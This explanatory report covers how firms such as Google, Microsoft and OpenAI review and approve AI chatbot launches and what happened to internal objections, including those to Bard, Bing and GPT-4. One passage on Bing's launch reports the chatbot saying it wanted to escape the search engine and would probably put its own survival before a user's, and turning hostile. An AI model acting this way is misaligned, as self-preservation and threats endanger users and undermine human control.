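# How consumer technology firms approve AI chatbot launches, and what happens to internal objections

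## How a consumer AI feature gets approved for launch

A launch review is the set of checks a product must pass inside a firm before its release to users. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other firms that offer chatbots to the public review new chatbots and new versions of existing ones this way. Staff describe the product, estimate the harm it could do and test it. A person or committee with the authority to release it then records an approval, called the sign-off. Employees or appointed advisers sometimes object during the review. What happens to an objection depends a good deal on when they raise it and whether they can hold up the release or only comment.

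Firms write most of these procedures themselves, but the law requires some steps. UK and EU law require a written data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any high-risk processing of personal data. An EU code of practice adds a risk process for the most capable general-purpose models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that process applies before a firm releases or significantly updates such a model, so a new chatbot feature built on an existing model may not trigger it. Google also reviews models and applications separately. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, approves models, while the applications built on them go through central expert risk reviews and separate product forums.

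### From intake form to rollback

Firms name and order the steps differently and often repeat some of them. A typical review starts with an intake form, on which the product team states what the feature does, who will use it, what data it collects and whether it remembers earlier conversations. In the triage step, the firm uses these answers to assign a risk level and a list of requirements. At Microsoft, employees answer a small set of factual questions and software routes them to the matching requirements, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). A closer "Sensitive Use" review follows if foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft counted more than 450 Sensitive Use reviews from July 2025 to June 2026, and nearly 2,500 reviews of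 generative AI products and features. Those figures don't show how many launches reviewers stopped. Because routing is automatic, a wrong answer on the form can send a risky product to a lighter review. Microsoft says it added quality controls alongside the new routing rules.

For anything above the lowest risk level, the product team then writes an impact assessment, usually with help from privacy, legal and safety specialists. They use the intake answers and the design to list possible harms, judge how likely and severe each one is, and choose a safeguard against it. When Microsoft reviewed Copilot Health, a health section of its chatbot, the team identified two main risks: answers not based on credible sources, and answers that lacked relevant facts because the user had left them out. It addressed them with answer cards written by Harvard Health for more than 500 conditions and treatments,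 and with follow-up questions about symptoms. If the assessment is also a DPIA, the firm is legally required to seek the advice of its data protection officer, if it has one. It must also consult the regulator before processing the data if a high risk would remain despite the safeguards.

Testing comes next. In an offline evaluation, engineers run the candidate version on a prepared set of prompts and score the replies. In red teaming, people deliberately try to make the system behave harmfully. Product engineers share this work with central teams or outside specialists. Google's content red team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. The tests produce failure rates and examples of failures, and sometimes lead to a change in the product. While testing an image generator, Microsoft's staff noticed that a request for "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children, even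 though the prompt didn't mention them. They made the filter more sensitive, accepting that it would also block some harmless pictures.

A limited release gives the product to some real users. Microsoft first offered Copilot Health to selected adults in the United States, and Google phases its expansion by language and region. An A/B test is a stricter version in which some users get the new version, others keep the old one, and analysts compare the two groups. According to the newsletter Interconnects, OpenAI's A/B tests track engagement time and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. These measures show whether people like a chatbot but are much weaker evidence of whether it is good for them. Because a limited release already exposes real users to the product, someone has to approve it beforehand, often through a less formal process than the one for the full release.

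The assessment, the test results and the reviewers' comments then go to the decision owner, the person or body that can approve a launch over a reviewer's objection. The decision owner approves the launch, refuses it, or approves it with conditions. A condition might restrict the feature to adults or to one country, or require a fix by a set date. A required fix can easily go unmade unless someone is responsible for it, because the pressure to finish the work drops once the product is out.

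After release, the product team and a trust-and-safety or security team monitor logs, user reports and error rates, and decide whether to keep the feature running, fix it or roll it back to the earlier version. Rolling back a chatbot does not undo the conversations people have already had with it. Microsoft has written playbooks for 13 kinds of AI incident. Its security response centre received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, and more than 600 of them became full AI safety or security cases.

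### What can stop a launch, and what can only argue against it

A blocking evaluation is a test whose failure stops a release until the team fixes the problem or someone grants an exception. The Microsoft team that runs a customer-service chatbot on the company's websites uses automated safety checks and halts deployment if the results miss the quality bar. An advisory reviewer can object but cannot stop a release. If a tester writes that a new version flatters people, the decision owner may consider the objection and launch anyway. But if the firm scores flattery on a fixed set of prompts and sets a limit, exceeding that limit holds up the release. Firms do turn advisory concerns into blocking ones. After a faulty ChatGPT update, OpenAI said it would treat problems in a model's behaviour as launch-blocking, like other safety risks, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem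 on GPT-4o's sycophancy*.

Firms should not necessarily turn every concern into a test that can block a launch. A test needs something to measure and an agreed limit, and the newest concerns usually have neither, so people raise them as opinions. Someone can grant an exception to a blocking test, but its practical advantage is that a particular person must decide to go ahead, whereas an opinion can be ignored without anyone taking action.

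Launch documents often fail to distinguish between reducing a risk and accepting it. A filter, an age limit or a smaller release reduces the risk. The risk that remains after accounting for planned safeguards is called residual risk, and it is almost never zero. Risk acceptance is a recorded decision to launch despite that remaining risk. Microsoft's rules for deploying other companies' AI applications require teams to "document residual risk along with the rationale for proceeding". Signing off doesn't make the product safer, but it leaves a record of who knew what, which is often the most useful record an outsider can get.

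### The three lines model

Risk managers often describe such arrangements with the three lines model, which became popular in banking after the 2007–2008 financial crisis. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) publishes the standard version. The first line is management and the product teams, who deliver the product and own its risks. The second line is specialists in risk, compliance or security, who support and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in which 75 percent of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. Schuett found no good study of whether the model reduces risk, and no sign that the big technology companies had adopted it, though all of them seemed to have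 an internal audit function. For chatbot firms, the model is most useful for describing who answers to whom.

In the three lines model, most of the people who review a chatbot sit in the second line or on the border between the first and the second. Schuett puts lawyers in the first line if they are responsible for making sure the product complies, and in the second if they only write opinions and have no decision power. Safety engineers who build a filter and then judge whether it is good enough do the work of both lines. Microsoft has a central Office of Responsible AI and also "champions" embedded in its product groups, who are closer to the work and its deadlines. FMSB's *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), guidance from a standards body for financial markets, warns that in-between positions like these (a "line 1.5") can dilute or fragment responsibility.

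In its 2020 text, the IIA allowed firms to blend the first two lines and conceded that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. The institute replaced that text on 8 July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position*. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, the risk-management writer Norman Marks objects that the second line now covers anyone who offers "specialized expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge", a description that fits many employees. This breadth matters for launches because being in the second line does not by itself give a privacy reviewer the power to block a release, which depends on the firm's own rules.

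Internal audit does not approve launches. Under the 2026 Three Lines Model, it takes on no management responsibility or decision-making authority (Mims, 2026, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*). It could, however, examine the launch review itself. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) suggest that auditors at the leading AI developers cover release gates, escalation routes and the controls on overriding them. They see little evidence that independent checking at these firms yet extends to this kind of governance.

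### An invented example

Suppose a firm wants to add a companion chatbot, designed for friendship or emotional support, to its messaging app for users aged 13 to 17. On the intake form, the product manager ticks the boxes for minors, open-ended conversation and memory across sessions, and the risk team rates the feature high-risk. The main harms identified in the impact assessment are emotional dependence and unsafe replies to teenagers who talk about self-harm.

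The team limits use to one hour a day and adds a classifier, a program that detects talk of self-harm and replaces the chatbot's reply with crisis information. Before the classifier was added, red-teamers got an unsafe reply in 12 of 200 simulated conversations about self-harm, or 6 percent. With it, they get one in 2 of 200, or 1 percent. The firm's blocking limit is 2 percent, so the feature passes, although nobody has a test for dependence.

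The risk team now rates the residual risk medium. The vice-president for the messaging product signs the approval on condition that the feature goes to 5 percent of teenagers in one country for six weeks and that the team rolls it back if unsafe replies exceed the limit. By signing, the vice-president accepts the risk that remains after the safeguards. If teenagers have 10,000 such conversations a month, a 1 percent failure rate still means about 100 unsafe replies.

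An objection could have changed this result at three points. At triage, a reviewer can contest the rating. If the product manager had described the feature as a general chat tool, it might have gone through with no specialist review, and the form is easy to correct before anyone has announced a launch date. When the team settles the residual rating, an evaluator could point out that 2 failures in 200 is a small sample, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.6 percent, well over the limit. A psychologist on the firm's advisory panel could also write that an hour a day with a character that remembers a teenager's secrets is enough time to form an attachment, and ask the firm to switch memory off. At sign-off, the vice-president can refuse, postpone, raise the minimum age or approve the launch anyway. By then a launch date exists, and the vice-president probably has a growth target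 that depends on it.

### Objections, outcomes and evidence

A documented objection is a concern about a specific launch, raised inside the firm or by its appointed advisers, and supported by a record or by a named or corroborated account. The psychologist's note would qualify, but a campaign group's open letter or an employee's general unease about the pace of AI would not. Five outcome codes describe what happened after each objection.

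- *Stopped*: the firm dropped the launch or the disputed feature.
- *Delayed*: the firm launched later than it had planned.
- *Changed*: the firm altered the design, the safeguards or the audience before release.
- *Overruled*: the firm launched and left the objection unmet.
- *Reversed after launch*: the firm withdrew or undid the disputed part once users had it.

A launch can receive several codes over time. If the vice-president approves it with memory switched on, the psychologist's objection counts as overruled. If the firm then removes memory two months later, the launch also counts as reversed.

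Outsiders learn of such episodes from a handful of sources, and these differ a great deal in what they can prove.

| Source | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Court exhibit | That someone at the firm wrote a particular message, when, and who received it | Whether the message was typical, since a litigant picked it, or what the recipient did about it |
| Complaint | What the plaintiff alleges | That the allegations are true |
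| Regulator's decision | Findings reached with legal powers to demand documents | Matters outside the law the regulator enforces, which often include staff dissent |
| Leak | What a document said, if it is authentic | Whether the firm adopted it, or what later drafts said |
| Company post-mortem | What the firm admits, sometimes in detail nobody else has | What the firm left out |
| Staff interview | What one person saw and remembers, including talks that left no paper | What happened in meetings that person did not attend |

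Complaints need the most care because they read like findings but contain allegations. The plaintiff's lawyers write them to win, before the other side has answered, and many cases settle without a court deciding what happened. A complaint may quote a genuine internal email, which is evidence, but the lawyers' account of what the email meant is still an allegation. Post-mortems have the opposite bias because the firm writes them. When OpenAI explained its faulty update, it volunteered that some expert testers had been uneasy about the model's tone, but it alone chose which parts of the review to describe. All six sources also overrepresent conflict, which skews any count of outcomes, because an objection that a firm quietly heeded seldom ends up in a lawsuit or a leak.

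## Google: a chatbot held back, then released as Bard

Google had a general-purpose chatbot nearly three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but its executives repeatedly refused to release it to the public. In March 2023, under the same written AI principles, they released Bard, which ran on a later model from the same project. Two of the company's reviewers had advised against the release.

### Meena and LaMDA

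Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google's YouTube, started the chatbot as a side project around 2018. *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) introduced it under the name Meena. The project aimed to build a chatbot that could discuss almost anything, at a time when most chatbots could handle only a narrow range of subjects. 9to5Google (2020) reported that Google published the research without a demo because of concerns about safety and bias. The company was still considering whether to give outsiders the trained model.

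The Meena team wanted at least a limited release, similar to how OpenAI had given researchers a version of GPT-2, an earlier language model, while keeping it from the general public. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, told the Wall Street Journal that Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. The Journal's article, which Fox Business also ran as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, is the fullest account of these refusals. A Google spokesman gave a vaguer explanation, saying that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that the company had barred wider releases for various reasons over the years.

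Noam Shazeer, who had helped develop the Transformer, the type of model behind ChatGPT and its rivals, later joined the project. The team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. Shazeer and De Freitas pressed Google to let outside researchers use it, to build it into the Google Assistant voice helper, and later to offer a public demo. The Assistant team ran experiments with LaMDA, but executives would not allow the demo. At the company's annual conference in May 2021, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, played two prerecorded conversations in which LaMDA answered questions as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane, but the audience could not try the chatbot themselves.

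Both researchers left late that year, although Pichai had personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA. He had not promised to release it. The researchers had told colleagues they were frustrated that they could not release the chatbot to the public, and Shazeer later said in a video interview that they "decided we'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup". Their startup, Character Technologies, released its Character.AI chatbots to the public in 2022 and added some of their safety limits only after launch. Google's refusal to release its own chatbot had helped push two of the people who knew most about the technology into a company where they could decide for themselves when to launch.

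Google probably had other reasons for the refusal besides safety and fairness. Current and former employees told the Journal that years of controversy had left executives worried that a public demo could harm Google's reputation and its search advertising business, which brought in most of its parent company's nearly $283 billion in annual revenue. Some staff also remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users got it to praise Hitler.

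Google's position on releasing its chatbots also shifted. The company fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer, after he published conversations with LaMDA and claimed it was sentient. He said Google had considered releasing a version in May 2022 but dropped the idea when his claims caused controversy inside the firm. Google has said his concerns lacked merit, and nobody else has publicly confirmed his account of the release plan. During 2022, Google let outsiders try some experimental LaMDA applications through a site called AI Test Kitchen. The public release of Meena therefore counts as stopped, and LaMDA's as delayed and then narrowed. Nobody has said publicly which reviewer or executive first objected.

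### The AI Principles review before Bard

Google adopted its seven AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a military drone project. Two of them are that AI should be "built and tested for safety" and that it should avoid unfair bias. By 2022, three levels of staff applied the principles to products, according to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022). Privacy and trust-and-safety specialists worked inside the product teams. Central reviewers, including the Responsible Innovation group under Jen Gennai, were the next level up. The Advanced Technology Review Council, a rotating committee of senior product, research and business executives, was the highest level.

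Reviewers first estimated a product's inherent risk, meaning its risk before any safeguards, from how severe, likely and frequent its harms would be, then matched safeguards to those harms. Google also asked them to consider the harm of *not* launching, such as leaving a medical problem unsolved. A review could end in approval, approval with conditions or non-approval, according to Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation*. Applications that might affect several product areas went to the council for a final decision. The council was therefore the natural body to decide on a chatbot that Google also hoped to build into search.

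The process could hold a product back. Reviewers of Imagen, a model that generates pictures from text, saw that it could be used to make deepfakes and sexual images of people, so Google blocked all images of people, even in internal tests. Employees complained that other companies' models allowed them, so researchers generated 20,000 synthetic faces and showed that an existing classifier could pick out the photorealistic ones. Google then allowed images of people without photorealistic faces, but did not release Imagen to the public because it still showed social biases. LaMDA went through eleven reviews, and the council examined it twice in 2022, each time deciding to prioritize testing and guardrails over a quick release.

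But reviews did not cover everything. Google wrote that a team "can request" a review before launch. Two employees told Bloomberg in 2023 that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary outside the cloud business, except in sensitive areas such as biometrics and children. Bloomberg's investigation drew on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former workers. Insurance Journal also published it as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).

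### "Code red"

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by December Google's leaders had declared a "code red" over the competition. They also proposed a "green lane" to shorten the assessment of potential harms, according to a New York Times report that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) cited. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, met the executives on the review council and told them Pichai was pushing hard for a release. Gennai, who was there, described the meeting to her staff in a recording the Times reviewed. By her account, Walker's message was "This is the company priority", followed by "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Some executives answered that they would maintain safety standards.

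Gennai gave her own group a related message in December. Google scored products on several measures of readiness, and child safety still required 100 percent. But she said fairness might not have to reach 99 percent, and "80, 85 percent, or something" could be enough for a launch. Gennai, who led the review team, proposed this lower threshold before the team had finished assessing Bard, though her remark doesn't prove that Bard launched with a score in that range.

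Employees told Bloomberg that, in the same period, Google's leaders thought the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an experiment. Google's announcement, *Try Bard and share your feedback*, described Bard as "an early experiment" (Hsiao and Collins, 2023).

Bard often alarmed staff who tried it before its release. One called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third wrote that its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee posted a message to an internal group asking the company not to launch Bard, and nearly 7,000 people viewed it. Many of them agreed that Bard got simple facts wrong. Others in the company thought Bard's safety checks were sufficient and that it was safer than competing chatbots.

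Google's safety and ethics staff had reasons to be careful about objecting. In late 2020 and early 2021, Google had pushed out Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team, after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google gave other reasons for both departures. Nyalleng Moorosi, a former Google researcher, called it "a scary time" for those who stayed. By early 2023, according to the workers Bloomberg interviewed, managers had told safety and ethics staff not to obstruct or try to kill the generative AI products.

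### The altered risk evaluation

In March 2023, two reviewers on Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking Bard's imminent release, because they believed it was not ready despite its safeguards. Two people familiar with the process told the New York Times that Gennai changed the document, removing the recommendation and playing down the severity of the risks. Communications Today also ran the Times's April 2023 article, under the title *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Gennai had overruled the evaluation.

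Gennai disputed much of this. She told the Times that because Bard was an experiment, it was not the reviewers' place to say whether the launch should proceed. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration".

She also told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. She said she added to the reviewers' list of potential risks and sent the resulting analysis to a group of senior leaders in product, research and business. Those leaders "determined it was appropriate to move forward for a limited experimental launch", on condition of further training, stronger guardrails and suitable disclaimers. She didn't name the leaders, though the description fits the membership of the Advanced Technology Review Council. Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of the internal debates.

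In her reply, Gennai explains why she thought the recommendation didn't belong in the evaluation, but she does not dispute that she removed it. The accounts conflict over whether her changes made the risks seem less severe. Outsiders cannot settle this because neither article reproduces the evaluation before or after her changes. Both accounts could be partly right, since she may have added risks to the list and also softened the description of the worst ones.

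Google had described non-approval as a possible result of an AI Principles review. If Gennai's explanation means that reviewers of an "experiment" could list risks but not recommend against release, then calling Bard an experiment took away their strongest form of objection. Senior leaders received the analysis as Gennai had revised it, and neither she nor Google has said whether those leaders also learned that two reviewers wanted the launch blocked. If they knew, they accepted a risk that their specialists thought too high. If they didn't, they approved the launch without the review's most important finding.

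Google opened Bard to some users in the United States and the United Kingdom on 21 March. People had to sign up, and Google capped the number of exchanges in a conversation, according to a copy of the launch post on TechPowerUp. The reviewers had asked Google not to release Bard yet, and Google *overruled* them by releasing it within weeks. Google says the limits were a response to internal concerns, which would make the launch *changed* as well as *overruled*. But employees date the idea of calling Bard an "experiment" to December, three months before the reviewers submitted their evaluation, so the label can't have been a response to it.

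### The delay in Europe

Google had less freedom over the timing in the European Union. In June 2023 it told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its main EU privacy regulator, that it intended to launch Bard in the bloc that week. Silicon Republic reported that Graham Doyle, the deputy commissioner, said the regulator had received no detailed briefing and had not seen a data protection impact assessment or any supporting documents. He did not say that no assessment existed. The commission asked for the material urgently and put further questions to Google. "Bard will not now launch this week," Doyle said in a statement that Gizmodo also carried. *Google delays Bard AI tool rollout in EU* (Clark, 2023) reported that Google paused the rollout and said it was talking to regulators.

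Bard reached the EU on 13 July, a month later. The Irish regulator said Google had made several changes before the launch, mainly to be more open with users and give them more control. Users could now find out how Google used their data and opt out of some of those uses, according to Akin Gump's *Google announced it would roll out its AI chatbot, Bard* (2023), a law firm's summary. These changes concerned privacy and did not address the false and dangerous answers that had worried Google's staff.

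Bard was available in the UK from its first day. Twelve weeks later, on 15 June, the UK Information Commissioner's Office wrote to Google asking for copies of any impact assessments for Bard or for PaLM 2, the newer model that by then ran it (ICO, 2023). The regulator also asked whether Google had assessed how likely under-18s were to use the chatbot. It gave Google three weeks to answer and warned that it might otherwise use its legal power to demand the information. The request shows that the regulator was still seeking the assessments when Bard was already in use, but not that Google had skipped them.

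The EU delay came from a regulator, so it doesn't count as the result of an internal objection, but it is a useful comparison. The regulator held Bard back for a month without having seen the paperwork, which two specialists inside Google could not do even after testing their concerns against the product. The regulator could point to a written assessment that the law may require before launch, and Google could not avoid any such requirement by calling Bard an experiment. In September 2024 the Data Protection Commission (2024) opened a formal inquiry into whether Google should have carried out such an assessment before using Europeans' personal data to develop PaLM 2, and whether it had done so.

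### What had changed since the refusals

The model had improved, though probably not enough to explain the reversal. Bard launched on a smaller, optimised version of LaMDA, according to Axios' *Google begins public testing of Bard chatbot* (2023). Google told the Journal that it had raised LaMDA's scores for safety and accuracy over the years, and Bard in 2023 may well have been much safer than Meena in 2020. But the review council had chosen caution over speed for LaMDA as recently as 2022, and the model still invented answers. Elizabeth Reid, Google's vice president of search, compared such models to a child who makes up a plausible answer when it doesn't know the real one.

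The sign-up page, disclaimer and cap on conversation length were modest safeguards. They made the experiment safer, but Google could have used all three in the limited release that the Meena team had wanted years earlier, so they don't explain why the company became willing to run one.

Competition explains the timing much better. Google came close to saying so when it told the Journal that it often reassesses its conditions for releasing products, and that it wanted to put Bard in testers' hands, even if imperfect, because there was so much excitement about the technology. Google had a commercial interest in holding LaMDA back while an embarrassing chatbot could only damage its search business. After ChatGPT's release, staying out of the market could damage that business too, so the same interest favoured releasing Bard.

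As the competition changed, Google's review process kept its structure, but its leaders discussed lower limits and a faster route to approval, and Gennai treated recommending against a launch as outside the reviewers' role. Executives released Bard despite safety concerns. The earlier refusal to release Meena is weaker evidence of the reviewers' power than it appears, because executives were also cautious then, and outsiders cannot tell whether their caution or the safety concerns stopped the release.

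The executives' choice has a reasonable defence. Some at Google had long argued that feedback from real users would improve the technology faster, and Nemade, who had seen Google hold Meena back, told Bloomberg that he saw some positive changes coming out of the code red. Google's own framework also let reviewers weigh the harm of not launching, but that meant harm to people who would go without a useful product, not harm to Google's position in search.

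### The launch review in 2026

Gennai later stopped leading Responsible Innovation, and Google moved about 90 percent of the team into trust and safety, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. A vice president for trust and safety and another executive presented the company's latest account of its process in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026).

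The main change on paper is that review no longer appears to depend on a team asking for it. Google now says it "systematically" reviews launches of both models and applications. Experts check each launch against standards based on the AI Principles, which Google revised in 2025. Google applies stricter protections for users under 18 and publishes model cards, short documents that describe how it made a model and what the model is for.

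Google also sets thresholds for severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with cyberattacks or harmful manipulation of users. With Gemini 3, it published a report on how it had tested the model against these thresholds and why it judged the model safe to deploy. It gave early access to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and obtained assessments from independent evaluators. These checks are much more specific than anything Google published about Bard's release. However, a complaint like the one about scuba diving would mainly be a matter for the application reviews, which Google describes in far less detail.

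Google's current list of governance forums does not include the Advanced Technology Review Council. A newer body, the AGI Futures Council, brings together senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, but advises on the long-term effects of AI and does not approve launches. In describing these forums, Google does not say who can approve an application over a reviewer's objection, or whether a reviewer's recommendation must reach that person unedited.

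## Microsoft and OpenAI: the Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft built its Bing chatbot on an OpenAI model, so both companies had a say in its release, whereas Google decided alone when to release the chatbot it had built. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, to review OpenAI's most capable models before release. But in late 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on people in India without the board's approval. Senior people at OpenAI later accused Sam Altman, its chief executive, of misstating what the safety board had approved or needed to approve.

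### What the board reviewed

Microsoft described the board in a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Microsoft and OpenAI established its procedures in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They agreed on capability thresholds at which a model needs a review before its first release or before either company builds it into a product. For each review, staff from both companies prepare a file showing how they identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. The file covers adversarial testing and, where appropriate, evaluations by outsiders. By the time of the summit, the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

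Microsoft runs its own later safety review, which covers the product as well as the model. It needs one because filters, hidden instructions and limits on use are added at the product stage and can change how a model behaves. The model in the product may also differ from the one people mean when they discuss an approval. According to a forum post, *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, by the time Bing's chatbot launched, OpenAI had already used human feedback to train GPT-4 to behave better, but Bing did not run on that version. If so, an approval of "GPT-4" would mean little unless it specified the version.

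Neither company appears to have published the board's membership, thresholds, voting rules or decisions. People who worked with the board speak of its "approval", which suggests that a refusal should have stopped a release. But outsiders don't know whether the two chief executives could overrule the board, or whether Microsoft had a contractual duty to obey it, so they can't tell whether it was a decision owner or an advisory reviewer.

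The board also had no settled methods. Helen Toner, an OpenAI director until November 2023, testified in 2026 that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that there is no clear-cut way to test for safety. She said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to The Verge's trial coverage, which techyes copied under the title *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*.

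### The India test

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had quietly tested a version of Bing in India that contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He said he had heard that Microsoft did this without the safety board's approval. He also said the board learned of the test afterwards and did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the chatbot more widely.

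Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, first told the newspaper that the India tests had not used GPT-4. Microsoft then confirmed that they had. The Times reported the confirmation that same month, while Madhyamam, an Indian newspaper, dates it to after a New Yorker investigation in 2026. Either way, Microsoft has confirmed what had previously rested on a former employee's second-hand account.

Microsoft had already given a partial account in February 2023, when it told Semafor that it "began testing a chat feature based on earlier models in India in late 2020". That statement can be true, but it gave readers no reason to suspect that Microsoft had added GPT-4 to the tests two years later.

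The long history of testing also makes it harder to tell how GPT-4 affected users. Fortune (2023) reported that a user in India complained about the chatbot on 23 November 2022, and Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* found that the problems resembled those that later made news in the United States. The date fits the GPT-4 test, but no public evidence establishes which model wrote the replies the user complained about.

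According to Madhyamam's summary of the New Yorker investigation, Microsoft went ahead with the test against OpenAI's advice and kept it from OpenAI's leadership. Both claims can be true if the people at OpenAI who gave the advice never learned that Microsoft had ignored it, or learned but didn't tell the leadership.

OpenAI's directors found out about the test by accident, when an employee told one of them after a board meeting, Windows Central reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. Altman had attended the meeting but hadn't mentioned the test. Madhyamam identifies the director as Tasha McCauley. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who summarised the Journal's reporting in *OpenAI #12*, goes further than the other accounts by writing that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to run the test. The others attribute the decision to Microsoft and fault Altman for his silence.

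If OpenAI advised against the test, Microsoft overruled it. OpenAI was a separate company, but it shared responsibility for the safety review, so its advice was much closer to an internal objection than to outside criticism. Nobody asked the safety board, so it had no chance to object. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New Yorker that the episode was "kind of completely ignored". No account mentions a penalty for Microsoft or a pause in its access to the model.

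### Bing's release in February 2023

Microsoft launched the new Bing, which combined web search with a chatbot, to a limited set of users on 7 February 2023. Before the launch, OpenAI and Microsoft red-teamed the model together, and a team of specialists then ran many rounds of red teaming on the chatbot, according to Microsoft's paper for the UK summit. Other testers used it as ordinary people would, to find harms that could occur without anyone trying to provoke them.

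The problems occurred mostly in long conversations. In one, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, that it loved him and that he was not happily married. It became hostile with other users. It told Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published some of its hidden instructions, that he was a threat to its security and that it would probably put its own survival before his.

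Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, each made up of one question and one reply. It had already acknowledged that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model. The limit did not slow the wider release for long. By 22 February Microsoft was putting the chatbot on phones, according to the Associated Press article *Despite strange A.I. behavior and major fixes Microsoft is bringing its Bing* (2023).

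Microsoft limited the length of Bing conversations only after the chatbot had alarmed people. In its paper for the summit, Microsoft lists the limit with content filters and a gradual release as steps it took to manage Bing's risks, so a reader could easily mistake it for a planned safeguard.

Microsoft had some warnings before the release. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to move slowly in putting GPT-4 into Bing, because it might take time to reduce the inaccurate and strange replies. The Tribune ran an agency summary of the report, *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*. In India, at least one user had complained about the chatbot's behaviour more than two months before the launch. The Decoder wrote in a headline that Microsoft knew the bot was "a little weird" and launched it anyway.

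There is less evidence that Microsoft knew how much worse the chatbot would get as a conversation went on. Its testers had looked for harmful content, invented facts and ways to break the safeguards. A tester who asks a few pointed questions and then starts a new conversation could miss behaviour that appears only after an hour of intimate conversation. The warnings gave Microsoft reason to expect strange replies, but probably not a declaration of love to a newspaper columnist.

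The Decoder also gave the best argument for Microsoft's choice: society may get the benefits of large AI models only by taking part in their development. A preview for a limited group is a sensible way to do that, and it let Microsoft fix the problem within days. But OpenAI's advice was about speed, and Microsoft *overruled* it with no safety reason to hurry. The five-turn limit then *reversed* one part of the launch, the open-ended conversation, although nobody is known to have objected to that feature in advance.

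### The disputed approvals

OpenAI's directors were meant to oversee Altman, but they depended on him for much of what they knew about launches. Toner said in a 2024 interview that the board learned of ChatGPT's release "on Twitter" (Fortune, 2024). She also said that when directors raised concerns, Altman could always give an "innocuous-sounding explanation".

In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later checked and found that it had approved only one. This account comes from a book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, as summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. If it is right, the directors believed for a time that two unapproved enhancements had passed review.

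Another dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the safety board. She checked with Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, who had not said that, according to the Journal.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, included the episode in a 52-page memo that he sent to the independent directors before they fired Altman in November 2023. The section was headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". The memo later became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and lawyers questioned Sutskever about it in a deposition on 1 October 2025. He said the screenshots in that section came from Murati and that he had not spoken to Kwon. He did not know whether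 GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said second-hand knowledge was "an invitation for further investigation".

Sutskever's memo therefore adds little to Murati's own account, since he got the story from her. Her testimony is much stronger evidence. In a video deposition heard in court in May 2026, a lawyer asked her whether Altman had been telling the truth about the legal department, and she answered "No", according to a Verge article copied by techyes (2026). Futurism's *Under Oath* gives the same account. Neither report names the new AI model involved, but the details match the GPT-4 Turbo episode in Sutskever's memo.

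Murati also testified that she made sure the model went through the safety board. But Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, according to Piedmont Exedra. Molo put this to David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit organisations, who said a board of directors could not accept such conduct, but Schizer was giving an opinion on facts that Molo asked him to assume. Murati's account is more credible than Molo's because she was the executive who dealt with the matter and had little reason to protect Altman.

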